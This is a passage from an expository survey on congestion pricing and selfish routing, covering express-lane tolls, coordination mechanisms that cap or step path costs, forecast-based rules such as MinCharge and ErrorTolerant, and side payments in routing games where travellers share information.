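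*Value Pricing or Lexus Lanes?* (Cook and Li, 2024) uses toll transactions from the I-405 express lanes in Washington State to model where and when people drive. Even drivers who seldom pay can benefit, because they have a faster option when they are in a hurry. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Low Income Drivers Gain from Congestion Pricing* (2023), quotes Cook and Li's further findings that speed and throughput both increased after tolling began and that the toll lanes offer low-income drivers a favourable trade between money and time.

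A before-and-after comparison also picks up anything else that changed on the road, so it is weak evidence of the toll's own effect. Still, a rise in both speed and throughput is hard to explain with a fixed set of lanes whose travel time simply rises with traffic. More cars on such lanes would mean slower trips on average, unless traffic had been very poorly divided between them before the toll. *Pareto Improvements from Lexus Lanes* (Hall, 2015) models highways on which heavy traffic also reduces the number of cars that get through. There, a well-designed toll on some of the lanes can leave every driver better off before anyone spends the revenue, which is impossible on parallel paths with affine costs.

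Operators can also ease tolls for particular drivers by giving them credits to spend on the express lanes or by discounting their tolls. *Credit-Based vs. Discount-Based Congestion Pricing* (2026) compares the two on highways with tolled express lanes and finds that either can result in the lower societal cost, depending on the network, the users and how the authority defines that cost.

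## Altering travel costs when demand is not known in advance

The tolls in the last section leave users better off only if the authority refunds the money, and nobody can refund a delay. Christodoulou and colleagues ask what an authority can achieve if every cost it adds is a real loss. It may raise the travel cost of a path but never lower it, and the raised cost can depend only on the traffic on that path. It must also fix the raised costs before it knows the demand, which an adversary then chooses. A rule that meets these conditions is a coordination mechanism, and its score is the

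engineered price of anarchy = the highest value, over all demands, of (equilibrium total with raised costs) ÷ (optimal total with original costs)

Marginal-cost tolls do badly by this measure. On Pigou's roads at a demand of 1/2, they double everyone's cost without changing the flow, so the ratio is 2. Without tolls, the ratio on these roads is at most 4/3 at any demand.

The problem is hard because each path's rule uses only that path's traffic. Christodoulou and colleagues point out that a rule based on the traffic on all the parallel paths could achieve a ratio of 1.

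### Why smooth changes cannot help

If the original costs are continuous and never fall as traffic grows, replacing them with higher continuous costs cannot lower the total cost, including the increases, at any demand. To prove this, we compare the cost per user at the ordinary equilibrium, L, with the cost per user at an equilibrium under the raised costs at the same demand.

1. If the flow is the same, every user bears at least as much as before.
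2. If the flow is different, some path carries more traffic than before. That path cost at least L before, since no path costs less than L at equilibrium. It now has more traffic and a raised cost, so it still costs at least L.
3. Because the raised costs are continuous, all used paths have the same cost. The path in step 2 is in use, so every user bears at least L.

Only step 3 needs continuity. If a path's cost jumps at some level of traffic, two used paths can have different costs at equilibrium. Suppose Pigou's narrow road still costs x up to a traffic of 1/2, but its cost is infinite above that. At a demand of 1, half the users take the narrow road at a cost of 1/2 and the others take the wide road at a cost of 1. Users of the wide road would like to switch, but the narrow road's cost would become infinite if any more of them did. This flow is optimal, and the cap also produces the optimal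 flow at every other demand, with no added cost for anyone.

When costs can jump, equilibrium needs a slightly different definition, in which users compare the cost of their own path with the cost another path would have after a small amount of extra traffic joined it. The jump also has to come just above the threshold. If the narrow road cost x when its traffic x was below 1/2, and 2 when its traffic was 1/2 or above, there would be no equilibrium at a demand of 1. Users of the wide road would move to the narrow road if it carried less than 1/2, and users of the narrow road would leave if it carried 1/2 or more.

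### Capping the quicker paths

Christodoulou and colleagues extend this cap to any number of paths with affine costs. As before, the width of a path is the amount of traffic that raises its cost by 1, and r_j is the demand at which selfish users open path j. The planner opens it at half that demand. The loss is large when a path is far wider than all the quicker ones together, so the rule makes selfish users open such a path as early as the planner would:

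1. Number the paths in order of their cost when empty, and choose a factor R of at least 2 for each path after the first.
2. Mark every path whose width is more than its factor R times the combined width of all the quicker paths.
3. Take the marked paths in order. For each one, find the demand r_j/2 at which the planner opens it, and cap every quicker path that has no cap yet at the traffic it carries at that demand.

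For example, suppose three paths have costs x, 1 + x/10 and 2 + x/100. Their widths are 1, 10 and 100, so with R = 4 the rule marks the second and third. Selfish users open the second path at a demand of 1 and the third at 12, while a planner opens them at 0.5 and 6. The first path is capped at 0.5, the traffic it carries when demand reaches 0.5. All further traffic goes to the second path, which carries 5.5 when demand reaches 6, and this becomes its cap. The third path has no cap.

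At a demand of 12 without the caps, selfish users put 2 on the first path and 10 on the second. Each user's cost is 2, so the total is 24. The optimal total is about 20.82, which gives a ratio of 1.15. With the caps, the three paths carry 0.5, 5.5 and 6 at costs of 0.5, 1.55 and 2.06. The total falls to about 21.14 and the ratio to 1.015, but the half of users on the third path are 3% worse off than without the caps.

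| Demand | Ratio without caps | Ratio with caps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.294 | 1.003 |
| 6 | 1.027 | 1.032 |
| 12 | 1.153 | 1.015 |
| 120 | 1.009 | 1.037 |
| 1,200 | 1.000 | 1.093 |
| Limit for heavy traffic | 1 | 1.11 |

The caps remove both peaks but do harm in heavy traffic, when the third path has to take all the extra users even though the other two have room. The third path has 100 of the 111 units of width, so the ratio approaches 111/100. The worst ratio over all demands still falls from 1.29 to 1.11.

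### What the caps guarantee

For two paths, the choice of R balances these two kinds of loss. If the second path is at most R times as wide as the first, the rule does nothing, and the ratio is at most

(4 + 4R)/(4 + 3R)

which rises with R. If the second path is wider than that, the rule caps the first path at the traffic it carries when the planner opens the second. Up to that demand, the capped flow and the optimum are the same. Let D be their total at that point, let y be any further demand, and let b be the cost of the second path when empty. The capped flow sends all of y along the second path, so its total is D + b·y + y²/w, where w is the width of the second path. The optimum is D + b·y + y²/W, where W is the combined width. The ratio is therefore at most W/w, which is below 1 + 1/R. With R = 4, both limits are 5/4.

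For any number of paths, Christodoulou and colleagues prove that suitable factors keep the ratio strictly below 4/3, but the margin shrinks as K grows. If the rule marks no path, their bound is

4P²/(3P² + 1)

where P is the product of (1 + R) over all the factors. If it marks a path, the bound for that path and the slower ones grows by a factor of (1 + 1/R)². Each additional path needs a larger factor R to keep this growth small, and larger factors push the first bound towards 4/3. For three paths, these formulas guarantee a ratio less than 0.00001 below 4/3. The rule may do better than its proof, but its weakness is real.

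Suppose the factor is 7 throughout, and three paths have widths 1, 7 and 56, with empty costs of 0, 1 and slightly above 1. No path is more than 7 times as wide as all the quicker ones together, so the rule leaves the costs unchanged. The two slower paths together are 63 times as wide as the first, and at a demand of 1 the ratio is about 1.326. Adding more paths in the same pattern brings the ratio arbitrarily close to 4/3. Christodoulou and colleagues left open whether any coordination mechanism can keep the ratio a fixed distance below 4/3 for every K.

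Wang, Yeh and Chen (2016), in *An Improved Tax Scheme for Selfish Routing*, give a bound that does not depend on K, although their tolls rise in steps with the total traffic on all paths and so are not coordination mechanisms in the strict sense. Let 1 + ε be the smallest ratio between the demands at which selfish users open one path and the next, counting any ratio above 2 as 2. The engineered price of anarchy is then below

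4/3 − (1/3)·(ε/3)³

In the three-path example, paths open at demands of 1 and 12, so ε is 1 and the bound is 1.321. If successive openings are only 10% apart, the bound is only about 0.00001 below 4/3. Wang and colleagues have a second toll scheme that guarantees a better bound of 1.281 when the paths fall into groups, such as motorways, local roads and railways, that are similar within each group and very different between groups.

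### The best rule for two paths

A permanent cap makes travel costs higher than necessary in heavy traffic. For two paths, Christodoulou and colleagues improve on it by raising the first path's cost to a finite level over a limited range of traffic. Within that range, the cost stays at the level the original cost reaches at the top of the range. Outside the range, the original cost applies.

About the hardest case for this rule is a pair of paths with costs x and 1 + x/2.1. Without a rule, the ratio peaks at 1.204, at a demand of 1. The best step starts when the first path carries about 0.976 and holds its cost at about 1.242 until its traffic also reaches 1.242. The ratio is then highest at two demands:

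- At a demand of 0.976, everyone is still on the first path, though the planner would have moved some of them to the second.
- Just above a demand of 1.48, the second path has become as expensive as the step. The next users go to the first path and trigger it, so everyone there suddenly bears 1.242.

Starting the step earlier would lower the first peak and raise the second. The best compromise makes both peaks about 1.192. For all pairs of affine paths, this design gives an engineered price of anarchy between 1.191 and 1.192. Christodoulou and colleagues proved that no coordination mechanism for two paths does better if the raised costs never fall as traffic grows and an equilibrium exists at every demand. Pigou's roads are no longer the worst case, because a cap removes their loss entirely.

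### Speed limits and access control

A road authority could create such a step with a speed limit that applies only when traffic exceeds a threshold. It could approximate a cap with access control, which lets only a fixed number of vehicles onto the road per minute. Christodoulou and colleagues reason that if vehicles keep arriving faster than that, the queue at the entrance grows without end, which makes the road's cost infinite.

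In practice, a queue could undo the gain. At a demand of 1 on Pigou's roads, the narrow road takes 1/2 unit of time when capped and the wide road takes 1. Drivers would join the queue for the narrow road until the wait was also 1/2. The queue could stay at that length, with vehicles arriving as fast as the road admits them. Every trip would then take 1 unit of time, as it would without the cap. The continuity lemma applies again, because a wait can take any value between zero and infinity. Access control therefore needs a way to turn drivers away without making them wait, such as permits or bookings. A speed limit has a similar weakness if it switches rapidly on and off and drivers respond to the average travel time.

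### Rules that use a forecast

Authorities often have a reasonable forecast of demand from past traffic. Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Price of Anarchy via Predictions in Parallel-Link Networks*, study coordination mechanisms that use such a forecast and may be badly wrong about the actual demand. They first work out what a rule must do to produce the optimum, with no added cost, when the forecast is right. Let L be the highest cost on any used path at the optimum for the forecast demand. Then on every path used at that optimum:

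- the cost at the optimal traffic must stay as it was, since any increase would count as a loss;
- just above the optimal traffic, the cost must be at least L, since otherwise users of the most expensive path would switch.

These conditions are also sufficient, and they apply to any costs that rise with traffic. The MinCharge rule does the minimum needed to meet them. As soon as traffic on a quicker path exceeds its optimal level, the rule raises that path's cost to L and holds it there until the original cost reaches L.

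For any number of affine paths, MinCharge gives a ratio of 1 if the forecast is right, at most 4/3 if demand is lower than forecast, and at most 2 if it is higher. The bound is smaller for low demand because no path reaches its jump, so no user incurs an added cost. When demand slightly exceeds the forecast, every user's cost rises to L. At the optimum, all used paths have the same marginal cost M. An affine cost is always at least half the marginal cost, so each user's cost was at least M/2. Since L is at most M, the jump at most doubles the total cost.

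Any rule that is optimal when the forecast is correct has a worst-case price of anarchy of at least 2. For example, suppose one path costs x and another costs 2 + 2x, where x is the traffic on that path, and the forecast is just above 1. The optimum puts nearly everyone on the first path at a cost of about 1 and a few users on the second at about 2. To keep those few on the second path, the first path's cost must jump to 2 if they switch to it. If demand is then slightly higher than forecast, everyone's cost is about 2, which is about twice the optimum.

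A second rule, ErrorTolerant, postpones this jump. The authority chooses a tolerance, and the rule raises the costs of the quicker paths enough that extra traffic, up to that tolerance, goes to the slowest used path or to paths that were empty. The table compares the two rules on the three roads with costs x, 1 + x and 2 + x, for a forecast of 3 and a tolerance of 0.5. MinCharge raises the cost of each of the first two roads to 2.5, and ErrorTolerant raises it to 3.

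| Actual demand | Ratio with no rule | MinCharge | ErrorTolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.059 | 1.059 | 1.059 |
| 2.5 | 1.071 | 1.041 | 1.041 |
| 3 | 1.091 | 1 | 1 |
| Just above 3 | 1.091 | 1.364 | 1.000 |
| 3.5 | 1.071 | 1.235 | 1.024 |
| Just above 3.5 | 1.071 | 1.235 | 1.482 |
| 4.5 | 1.047 | 1.047 | 1.256 |
| 6 | 1.029 | 1.029 | 1.029 |

Tolerance protects against small forecast errors but causes a larger jump when the error exceeds it. For two paths with costs x and ax + b, Christodoulou and colleagues show that the worst ratio at any demand is exactly the larger of 2 and 1 + a. For more paths, they prove an upper bound of 2 + 2t·a/b, where t is the tolerance and ax + b is the cost of the slowest path used at the forecast optimum.

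An authority that uses MinCharge should therefore prefer a forecast that is too high to one that is too low. On the three roads, if the forecast is 3.5 and the actual demand is 3, the total is 5.67, two thirds of the way from the selfish total of 6 to the optimum of 5.5. If the forecast is 3 and the demand is 3.5, the total is 8.75, compared with 7.58 under no rule. An authority with no confidence in its forecasts would do better to use no rule, since the ratio then never exceeds 4/3.

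### Steeper costs and other networks

The worst-case ratio after a wrong forecast grows with the steepness of the costs. *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference version of the 2025 work covers parallel paths with polynomial costs of degree d. On such paths, a rule that is optimal when the forecast is correct can guarantee a ratio of d + 1 at best when the forecast is wrong. For travel times that rise with the fourth power of traffic, this ratio is 5, compared with 2.15 for selfish users without a rule.

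The 2026 paper covers networks of any shape and allows the authority to choose how far to trust the forecast. With affine costs, the authority chooses a number β from 1 to 2. When the traffic on a road exceeds a threshold, the road's cost rises from ax + b to βax + b. Each road's threshold is the flow it would carry at equilibrium under the forecast demand if every road cost βax + b. The costs don't change if β = 1, and if β = 2 the raised costs are marginal costs, so the thresholds are the optimal flow for the forecast demand.

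If the forecast is right, some equilibrium has a ratio of at most 4/[β(4 − β)]. However wrong the forecast is, every equilibrium has a ratio of at most 4/(4 − β²) for β up to √2, and at most β² for larger β. These limits are 1.19 and 1.56 when β = 1.2, and 1 and 4 when β = 2. On parallel paths, MinCharge improves on the limits for β = 2, with 1 and 2, and makes every equilibrium optimal when the forecast is right. Christodoulou and colleagues proved that in general congestion games, any rule that makes every equilibrium optimal when the forecast is right can have an arbitrarily large ratio when it is wrong.

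A rule may also be unable to tolerate small forecast errors when different users have different routes to choose from. Suppose two groups of users have a forecast demand of 1/2 each. Each group must use its own narrow road, which costs x when its traffic is x. To complete the trip, it can use either a wide road that costs 1 or the other group's narrow road. At the optimum, everyone completes the trip on the wide road, at a total cost of 3/2 each. Selfish users all take both narrow roads, at a cost of 2 each. To enforce the optimum, a rule has to raise the cost of each narrow road to at least 1 as soon as its traffic exceeds 1/2. If both groups are even slightly larger than forecast, both increases take effect and each user's cost is about 2 again.

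If all users share one origin and one destination, extra traffic can take the route with the highest travel cost among those already in use, without causing a jump. Christodoulou and colleagues use this to build a rule for any such network. The rule is optimal when the forecast is correct, and its ratio changes gradually as the forecast error grows, up to a tolerance that the authority chooses.

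## Users who share information: a loss that grows with the number of paths

Selfish users on roads and in queues ignore the delay they cause others, while travellers who share information ignore the benefit they could give others. Someone who takes an unpopular path can report things that nobody else has seen, but bears all the inconvenience of the detour and gets almost none of the benefit. *Dynamic routing for social information sharing* (Li, Courcoubetis and Duan, 2016) models travellers who notice shop promotions, restaurants, air quality or traffic on their way and report them to a shared app. Measured by welfare, the price of anarchy in this model is 1/K for K paths, so selfish users may get only half of the best attainable welfare with two paths and a tenth of it with ten.

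### The model

Many small users, with a total demand of 1, travel over K parallel paths. Path k has a fixed cost c_k for each of its users, and the lowest of these costs is zero. Each path holds an equal share of the available information, and no item appears on two paths. All reports go into one pool, called the content, and every user can see the whole pool whichever path they took.

Let v(x) be the value to each user of the items that a flow x collects on one path. This value never falls as x grows, but it rises more and more slowly, because later users mostly report what others have already reported. A user of path k has a payoff of

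v(x_1) + … + v(x_K) − c_k

and welfare is

v(x_1) + … + v(x_K) − (c_1·x_1 + … + c_K·x_K)

Suppose three paths cost 0, 3 and 6. Each path yields content worth 10 to every user if at least a third of the users take it, and proportionally less if fewer do.

| Flow on the three paths | Value of the pool | Total travel cost | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 20 | 1.5 | 18.5 |
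| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 30 | 3 | 27 |

The last row shows the optimum. When the flow on a path is below 1/3, each unit of traffic there adds 30 to the value of the pool, far more than its routing cost of 3 or 6.

### Why everyone takes the cheapest path

Selfish users end up in the first row. Suppose all 3,000 users are on the first path and one considers moving to the second. It takes 1,000 users to collect everything there, so this user would add 10/1,000 = 0.01 to the pool's value for each person. The 3,000 users together would gain 30, but the one who moved would gain 0.01 and lose 3.

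With negligibly small users, the gain to the person who moves disappears. The pool is worth the same to a user on any path, so only travel costs affect the choice, and the only equilibrium has everyone on the cheapest path. A planner would also count v′(x_k), the value that one more unit of traffic on path k adds for everyone, so at the optimum v′(x_k) − c_k is equal on all used paths. Selfish users ignore v′(x_k), just as drivers on a congested road ignore x·c′(x).

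Every user in the example would be better off at the optimum, where payoffs on the three paths are 30, 27 and 24, compared with 10 at equilibrium. The optimum would not last without a mechanism, because anyone on the third path could switch to the first, save 6 and still see practically the same pool. Li and colleagues propose side payments and restricted access to the pool as remedies, which the next two sections cover.

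In a group of nine, three users take the second path even if they are entirely selfish. Each of the first three to take it raises the pool's value by 10/3 for every user, including themselves, which is more than the cost of 3. With more than ten users, no entirely selfish user takes it.

### The 1/K bound

The proof compares the selfish outcome with the fullest possible pool.

1. At equilibrium, everyone takes the first path at no cost, so welfare is v(1).
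2. Travel costs can only reduce welfare, so the optimum is at most the highest value that the pool can have. Since v rises more and more slowly, an equal split gives the most valuable pool, which is worth K·v(1/K).
3. A larger group on a path never collects less than a smaller one, so v(1/K) is at most v(1), and the optimum is at most K·v(1).

It follows that

equilibrium welfare ÷ optimal welfare ≥ v(1)/[K·v(1/K)] ≥ 1/K

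The example above shows that no higher bound is possible. There, a third of the users collect as much on a path as all of them would, so v(1/3) = v(1), and the ratio is 10/27, or 0.37. It is above 1/3 only because travel costs 3 at the optimum. As the costs of the second and third paths shrink towards zero, the optimum approaches 30 and the ratio approaches 1/3. The same construction works for any K.

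Small detours therefore cause the largest relative loss. Even a tiny difference in cost keeps every selfish user on one path, while the planner can collect everything at almost no extra cost. If the three paths cost 0, 15 and 30, the optimum is 15 and the ratio rises to 0.67. If they cost 0, 30 and 60, the extra content is worth no more than the trips needed to collect it, so selfish choice causes no loss.

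The bound holds only if the lowest path cost is zero. Adding 9 to the cost of every path in the example reduces selfish welfare to 1 and the optimum to 18, a ratio of 1/18. Setting the lowest cost to zero is reasonable if people would make the trip anyway, because then only the extra cost of a detour counts against the benefit of sharing.

Li and colleagues also let all the routes begin with a shared road that has its own content, so selfish users and the planner collect the same content there. If that content is worth 10 in the example, the two welfare figures rise to 20 and 37, and the ratio improves from 0.37 to 0.54. If it is worth 100, the ratio is 0.87. The absolute loss is 17 in every case. The worst-case ratio is still 1/K, because the shared road may have no content.

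### How many reports it takes

The worst case needs so many users that a fraction of them can collect nearly everything on a path. Li and colleagues give a formula for how the content builds up. Suppose that the paths hold N items in total, N/K on each, and that each of n users reports φ different items picked at random from their own path. One user misses a particular item with probability 1 − Kφ/N. If a fraction x of the users take the path, all of them miss it with that probability raised to the power nx. The expected number of items that they report is therefore

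(N/K)·[1 − (1 − Kφ/N)^(nx)]

The table applies this to 300 items on three paths, with one report per user and negligible travel costs.

| Users | Items if all take one path | Items if they spread equally | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26.0 | 28.7 | 0.91 |
| 300 | 95.1 | 190.2 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 100.0 | 300.0 | 0.33 |

Thirty users seldom report the same item, even if they all take the same path, so they gain little by spreading out. Three thousand users all take the first path, where they report each item about 30 times, and leave the 200 items on the other paths unreported.

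The ratio also falls as the same 300 items are divided among more paths. With 300 users, it is 0.68 for two paths, 0.50 for three and 0.16 for ten. Users who spread out collect about 190 items in each case, but the single path that selfish users take holds 150 items when there are two paths, 100 when there are three and 30 when there are ten.

If information stays useful for a while, far fewer users are enough to cause a large loss. Li and colleagues consider repeated trips on two paths, with part of the pool going out of date between one round and the next. On three paths, the same reasoning gives a steady state in which selfish users know this fraction of the items on the cheapest path:

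(1 − m)/(1 − γm)

Here m is the probability that all the users in one round miss an item, and γ is the fraction of the pool that remains useful until the next round. If a tenth of the pool goes out of date each round, the 30 users in the first row of the table eventually know roughly 78 items when they all take one path and 154 when they spread out, so the ratio is 0.51 instead of 0.91. If only a hundredth goes out of date, the ratio is 0.35. The loss should therefore be larger for information about restaurants than for information about traffic jams, which goes out of date sooner.

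Reports from real vehicles do overlap heavily, though less evenly than the formula assumes. In *Quantifying the sensing power of crowd-sourced vehicle fleets*, O'Keeffe, Anjomshoaa and colleagues (2018) measured how much of a city's street network taxis cover in a day. About 5% of a fleet covers half of the street segments that taxis ever use, but covering 80% takes about 65% of the fleet, because taxis keep returning to popular streets and rarely visit quiet ones. If every segment were equally likely to be visited, about 12% of the fleet would cover that 80%. The 1/K bound still holds, since it requires only that adding users never reduces the information collected, but the figures in the table would change.

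Repeated reports can also be useful, as with air quality measurements. Yang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Internalizing sensing externality via matching and pricing for drive-by sensing taxi fleets*, value the readings that M vehicles take in one area at M^0.2, so doubling the number of vehicles adds only 15%. If this rule applied to paths with negligible travel costs, the ratio would be K^(−0.8) for any number of users, which is 0.42 for three paths and 0.16 for ten. These values are not far above the bound.

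### If travel costs rise with traffic

Li and colleagues justify fixed travel costs by assuming that the app's users are a small part of all traffic. Their reports can still overlap heavily, since a few thousand users can cover a city's main roads thoroughly without slowing them down. The assumption would not hold for an app that most drivers use.

In an appendix, they let costs rise in proportion to traffic on two paths and state that the price of anarchy is still 1/2. Pigou's two roads are a counterexample. Suppose each road yields content worth 1 once half the users take it. At equilibrium, everyone takes the narrow road and bears a cost of 1, and the pooled content is worth 1, so welfare is zero. If half the users took each road, the pooled content would be worth 2 and the total travel cost would be 3/4, so welfare would be 5/4 and the ratio is 0. The bound fails because its condition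 doesn't hold when congestion adds a cost to even the lowest-cost path.

Congestion can also eliminate the loss. If both roads have latency x, users split equally to avoid each other and so collect as much information as possible. The loss depends on whether selfish users settle on a flow that also explores the paths well.

### If content or users differ

For three or more paths, Li and colleagues assume that all users value the pool equally, but the bound doesn't need this assumption. Users get the same pool on every path, so even a user who values it twice as much still takes the lowest-cost path, and v can stand for the average value. Differences in how much users value the pool matter more once a mechanism requires them to pay for it or give up part of it.

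The figure of 1/K requires all paths to have equally valuable content. If some paths hold more valuable content, the same proof gives a different lower bound on the ratio, which is the cheapest path's share of the total value that all the paths would yield if everyone took each of them. That share can be close to zero. In a second appendix, Li and colleagues state that 1/2 also holds for two paths with unequal content, but the ratio can be as low as about 0.01 if the content on the cheap path is worth a hundredth of that on the other.

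Li and Duan (2023), in *Incentivizing Social Information Sharing Through Routing Games*, reach the same conclusion in a model where different types of user care about different paths. Without a mechanism, the price of anarchy is 0 for two or more paths, because selfish users all take the lowest-cost path even if none of them is interested in what is there.

Li and Duan also counted the points of interest on six roughly parallel routes across Los Angeles, from Beverly Hills to Chinatown. They found 17,724 in total, ranging from 2,116 each on Beverly Boulevard and Wilshire Boulevard to 3,875 on Sunset Boulevard. If all points are equally valuable, there are enough users to report everything on a route, and travel costs are negligible, the ratio is 0.12 when Beverly or Wilshire has the lowest travel cost and 0.22 when Sunset does. It would be 1/6, or about 0.17, if every route had the same number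 of points.

The loss is much smaller with only 2,000 users, the number in Li and Duan's experiments, each making one report. The content formula then gives a ratio of 0.68 if one of the poorest routes has the lowest cost and 0.83 if Sunset Boulevard does, because 2,000 reports are too few to collect all the information on even one of these streets.

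## Side payments among users who share information

Side payments charge users of some paths and pay users of others, which can give selfish users a reason to take higher-cost paths. Li and colleagues designed payments that achieve the optimum when all users value the shared content equally. When valuations differ, some users may leave, and the guarantee is much weaker.

### Why fixed payments are not enough

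The obvious scheme fixes each payment in advance. In the example with travel costs of 0, 3 and 6, the average travel cost at the optimum is 3, so each user pays 3 minus the travel cost of their own path. Users of path 1 pay 3, users of path 2 pay nothing, and users of path 3 receive 3. The budget balances, and each user's travel cost plus payment is 3.

However, everyone's burden is also 3 at any other flow. The pool is worth the same on every path, so nobody gains by switching and every flow is an equilibrium. In one equilibrium, everyone takes path 3 and welfare is 10 − 6 = 4, compared with 10 under no scheme. The budget also doesn't balance there, because everyone receives 3 and nobody pays.

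Fixed payments worked on the three congested roads discussed earlier because crowding makes a road less attractive. In the content model, travel costs don't change with traffic, so the payments must vary with it instead.

### Two paths

Suppose two paths cost 0 and c, and the planner wants a share y of the users on the costlier one. If its current share is x, Li and colleagues charge each user of the free path

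charge = y·c·(1 − x)/(1 − y)

and divide the proceeds equally among users of the costlier path. At the target, users of the free path pay y·c and the others receive (1 − y)·c, so everyone's burden is y·c.

For example, let c = 3 and y = 1/2. At the target, the charge and the refund are both 1.5. If only a quarter of users take the costlier path, the charge rises to 2.25 and each of these users receives 6.75, which attracts more users. If three quarters take it, the charge falls to 0.75 and each receives only 0.25, so some of them leave.

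Only one of the two payments needs an explicit rule. Li and Duan fix the charge at τ and let the refund vary with the numbers of payers and recipients. A user of the costlier path then receives τ(1 − x)/x, and the two burdens are equal only when x = τ/c. In the example, a fixed charge of 1.5 therefore also produces an equal split.

Side payments can correct congestion at the same time. If travel costs rise in proportion to traffic, the charge at the target is y times the difference between the two travel costs there. On Pigou's roads with shared content, the same payments of 1/4 that worked when congestion was the only problem raise welfare from zero to its optimum of 5/4.

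### Three paths

With three paths, the planner also has to keep the right balance between the two costlier ones. Let the travel costs be 0, c_2 and c_3, the current flows x_1, x_2 and x_3, and the target flows y_1, y_2 and y_3. The average travel cost at the target is C = y_2·c_2 + y_3·c_3. Li and colleagues' rule amounts to two transfers:

- Each user of path 1 pays x_1·C/y_1. Users of paths 2 and 3 receive the proceeds in the ratio y_2·c_2 to y_3·c_3, and each group divides its part equally.
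- Each user of path 2 pays x_3·(c_3 − c_2), and each user of path 3 receives x_2·(c_3 − c_2).

Each transfer balances its own budget as long as every path has some users. The burdens are

path 1: x_1·C/y_1

path 2: c_2 + x_3·(c_3 − c_2) − x_1²·y_2·c_2/(y_1·x_2)

path 3: c_3 − x_2·(c_3 − c_2) − x_1²·y_3·c_3/(y_1·x_3)

and all three equal C at the target.

In the example, users of path 1 pay 3. Users of path 2 receive 1 in the first transfer and pay 1 in the second, so they pay nothing overall. Users of path 3 receive 2 in the first transfer and 1 in the second, for a total of 3. These amounts are the same as in the fixed scheme, but here they change with the flow. A negative burden in the table means a user receives more than the trip costs.

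| Flow on the three paths | Burden on path 1 | Burden on path 2 | Burden on path 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 4.5 | 1.1 | −2.4 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | 3 | 2.8 | 0.5 |

At the target, the pool is worth 30 and each user's burden is 3, so welfare is 27 and each user's payoff is 27 instead of 10. Whenever all users value the content equally, each user's payoff at the target equals optimal welfare. Everyone is therefore at least as well off as without payments, and the price of anarchy rises from 1/3 to 1. Users have nothing to misreport, since the payments depend only on the path they take.

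### Why users return to the target

The target is stable only if users who drift away from it have a reason to return. Li and colleagues assume that users leave a path for one with a lower burden at a rate proportional to the traffic on the path they leave and to the difference in burden. They use a result from traffic research to show that these moves lead to equilibrium if the burdens satisfy a monotonicity condition. Roughly, this condition requires paths that gain users to become less attractive relative to paths that lose them.

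To test this, consider small changes z_1, z_2 and z_3 in the three flows. Multiply each path's change in traffic by the resulting change in its burden, and add up the three products. The sum is

(y_2·c_2/y_1)·(z_1 − x_1·z_2/x_2)² + (y_3·c_3/y_1)·(z_1 − x_1·z_3/x_3)²

Li and colleagues describe the matrix behind this sum as positive definite, which would make the sum positive for every change in the flows. This is slightly too strong, because both squares are zero if traffic grows by 10% on every path. But demand is fixed, so some paths can gain traffic only if others lose it, and the flows cannot all change in the same proportion. At least one square is therefore positive if the target uses all three paths, which is enough for the argument. The value of the pool also changes with the flow, but by the same amount for everyone, so it cancels out when total traffic is fixed.

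In the example, suppose traffic starts at the target and 1% of all users move from path 1 to path 3. The burdens become 2.91, 3.09 and 3.17, so path 1 is the most attractive and users move back.

Game theorists call a game with this property strictly contractive. Such a game has only one equilibrium, as *Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games* (2026) notes, so the planner need not worry about a worse one. Whether users reach the equilibrium depends on how they revise their choices. *Dissipativity Tools for Convergence to Nash Equilibria in Population Games* (2020) points out that users' choices in contractive games can cycle forever under some revision rules.

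According to Zusai (2018), in *Gains in evolutionary dynamics*, users return to equilibrium if they switch only when the gain exceeds their cost of switching, and choose the best of the options available to them at that moment. Users who imitate others may not return to equilibrium, because an overcrowded path has more users to copy and can go on attracting people after it has become the worse choice.

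### Refunds on nearly empty paths

The three-path rule divides by x_2 and x_3, so the refund per user grows without limit as either path empties. Suppose all 3,000 users in the example are on path 1. Each pays 9, and about 18,000 of the total is meant for users of path 3. The first user to try that path would collect all of it, and until then the planner holds money that nobody can claim. The model assumes that users move gradually, but a refund of that size could cause many of them to switch to path 3 at once.

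A gentler rule avoids this. Each user pays the average travel cost at the current flow minus the travel cost of their own path. This makes all burdens equal, as in the fixed scheme, but the budget now balances at every flow. Each user of path k also pays a surcharge of s·x_k/y_k, where s is a positive constant, and the surcharges are returned to all users in equal shares. The paths' burdens then differ only by the surcharge, which is the same on every path only at the target. With s = 3, the first user to leave path 1 in the example would receive 12 on path 2 or 15 on path 3.

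The gentler rule works for any number of paths that the target uses. Li and colleagues prove their own rule only for three paths and state that a similar approach applies to more. Such an approach does work if each pair of costlier paths has its own version of the second transfer. The burdens then still all equal C at the target, and the sum in the stability test has one squared term for each costlier path.

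### Users who value the content differently

Side payments are less effective when some users have little interest in the content. Valuations are private, so the planner can charge users only according to their path. The content is available on every path, so at equilibrium travel cost plus payment must be the same on all paths in use. If the payments sum to zero, this total equals the participants' average travel cost, and anyone who values the content at less than that will leave.

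Li and colleagues study two equal groups of users on two paths. Suppose the paths cost 0 and 6, and the content on each is worth up to 10 to the average user. The first group values it at 5% of the average and the second at 195%. At the optimum, the pooled content is worth 1 to a user in the first group, which is less than the burden, so that group would leave. The planner can send fewer users along the costlier path until the burden is low enough for the first group to stay, or it can let that group leave and set the best flow for the second.

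| Welfare | Half of all users needed to collect a path's content | A quarter needed |
|---|---|---|
| No payments | 10 | 10 |
| Both groups take part | 11.4 | 14.25 |
| Only the second group takes part | 9.75 | 18 |
| Optimum | 17 | 18.5 |

If it takes half of all users to collect a path's content, the second group alone can cover only one path, so the planner should keep both groups. If a quarter is enough, the second group can cover both paths, and the planner loses little by letting the first group go.

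In the worst case, the first group values the content at almost nothing, the travel cost is small, and collecting the content on each path takes half of all users. Even a small burden drives the first group away. If the planner keeps that group, nearly everyone has to take the free path, and if the group leaves, the others can collect only half the content. Welfare is about half the optimum in both cases. It cannot fall below half, because the planner can always set the payments to zero, and selfish users on two paths then achieve at least half the optimum. The price of anarchy with side payments is therefore 1/2, the same as without them.

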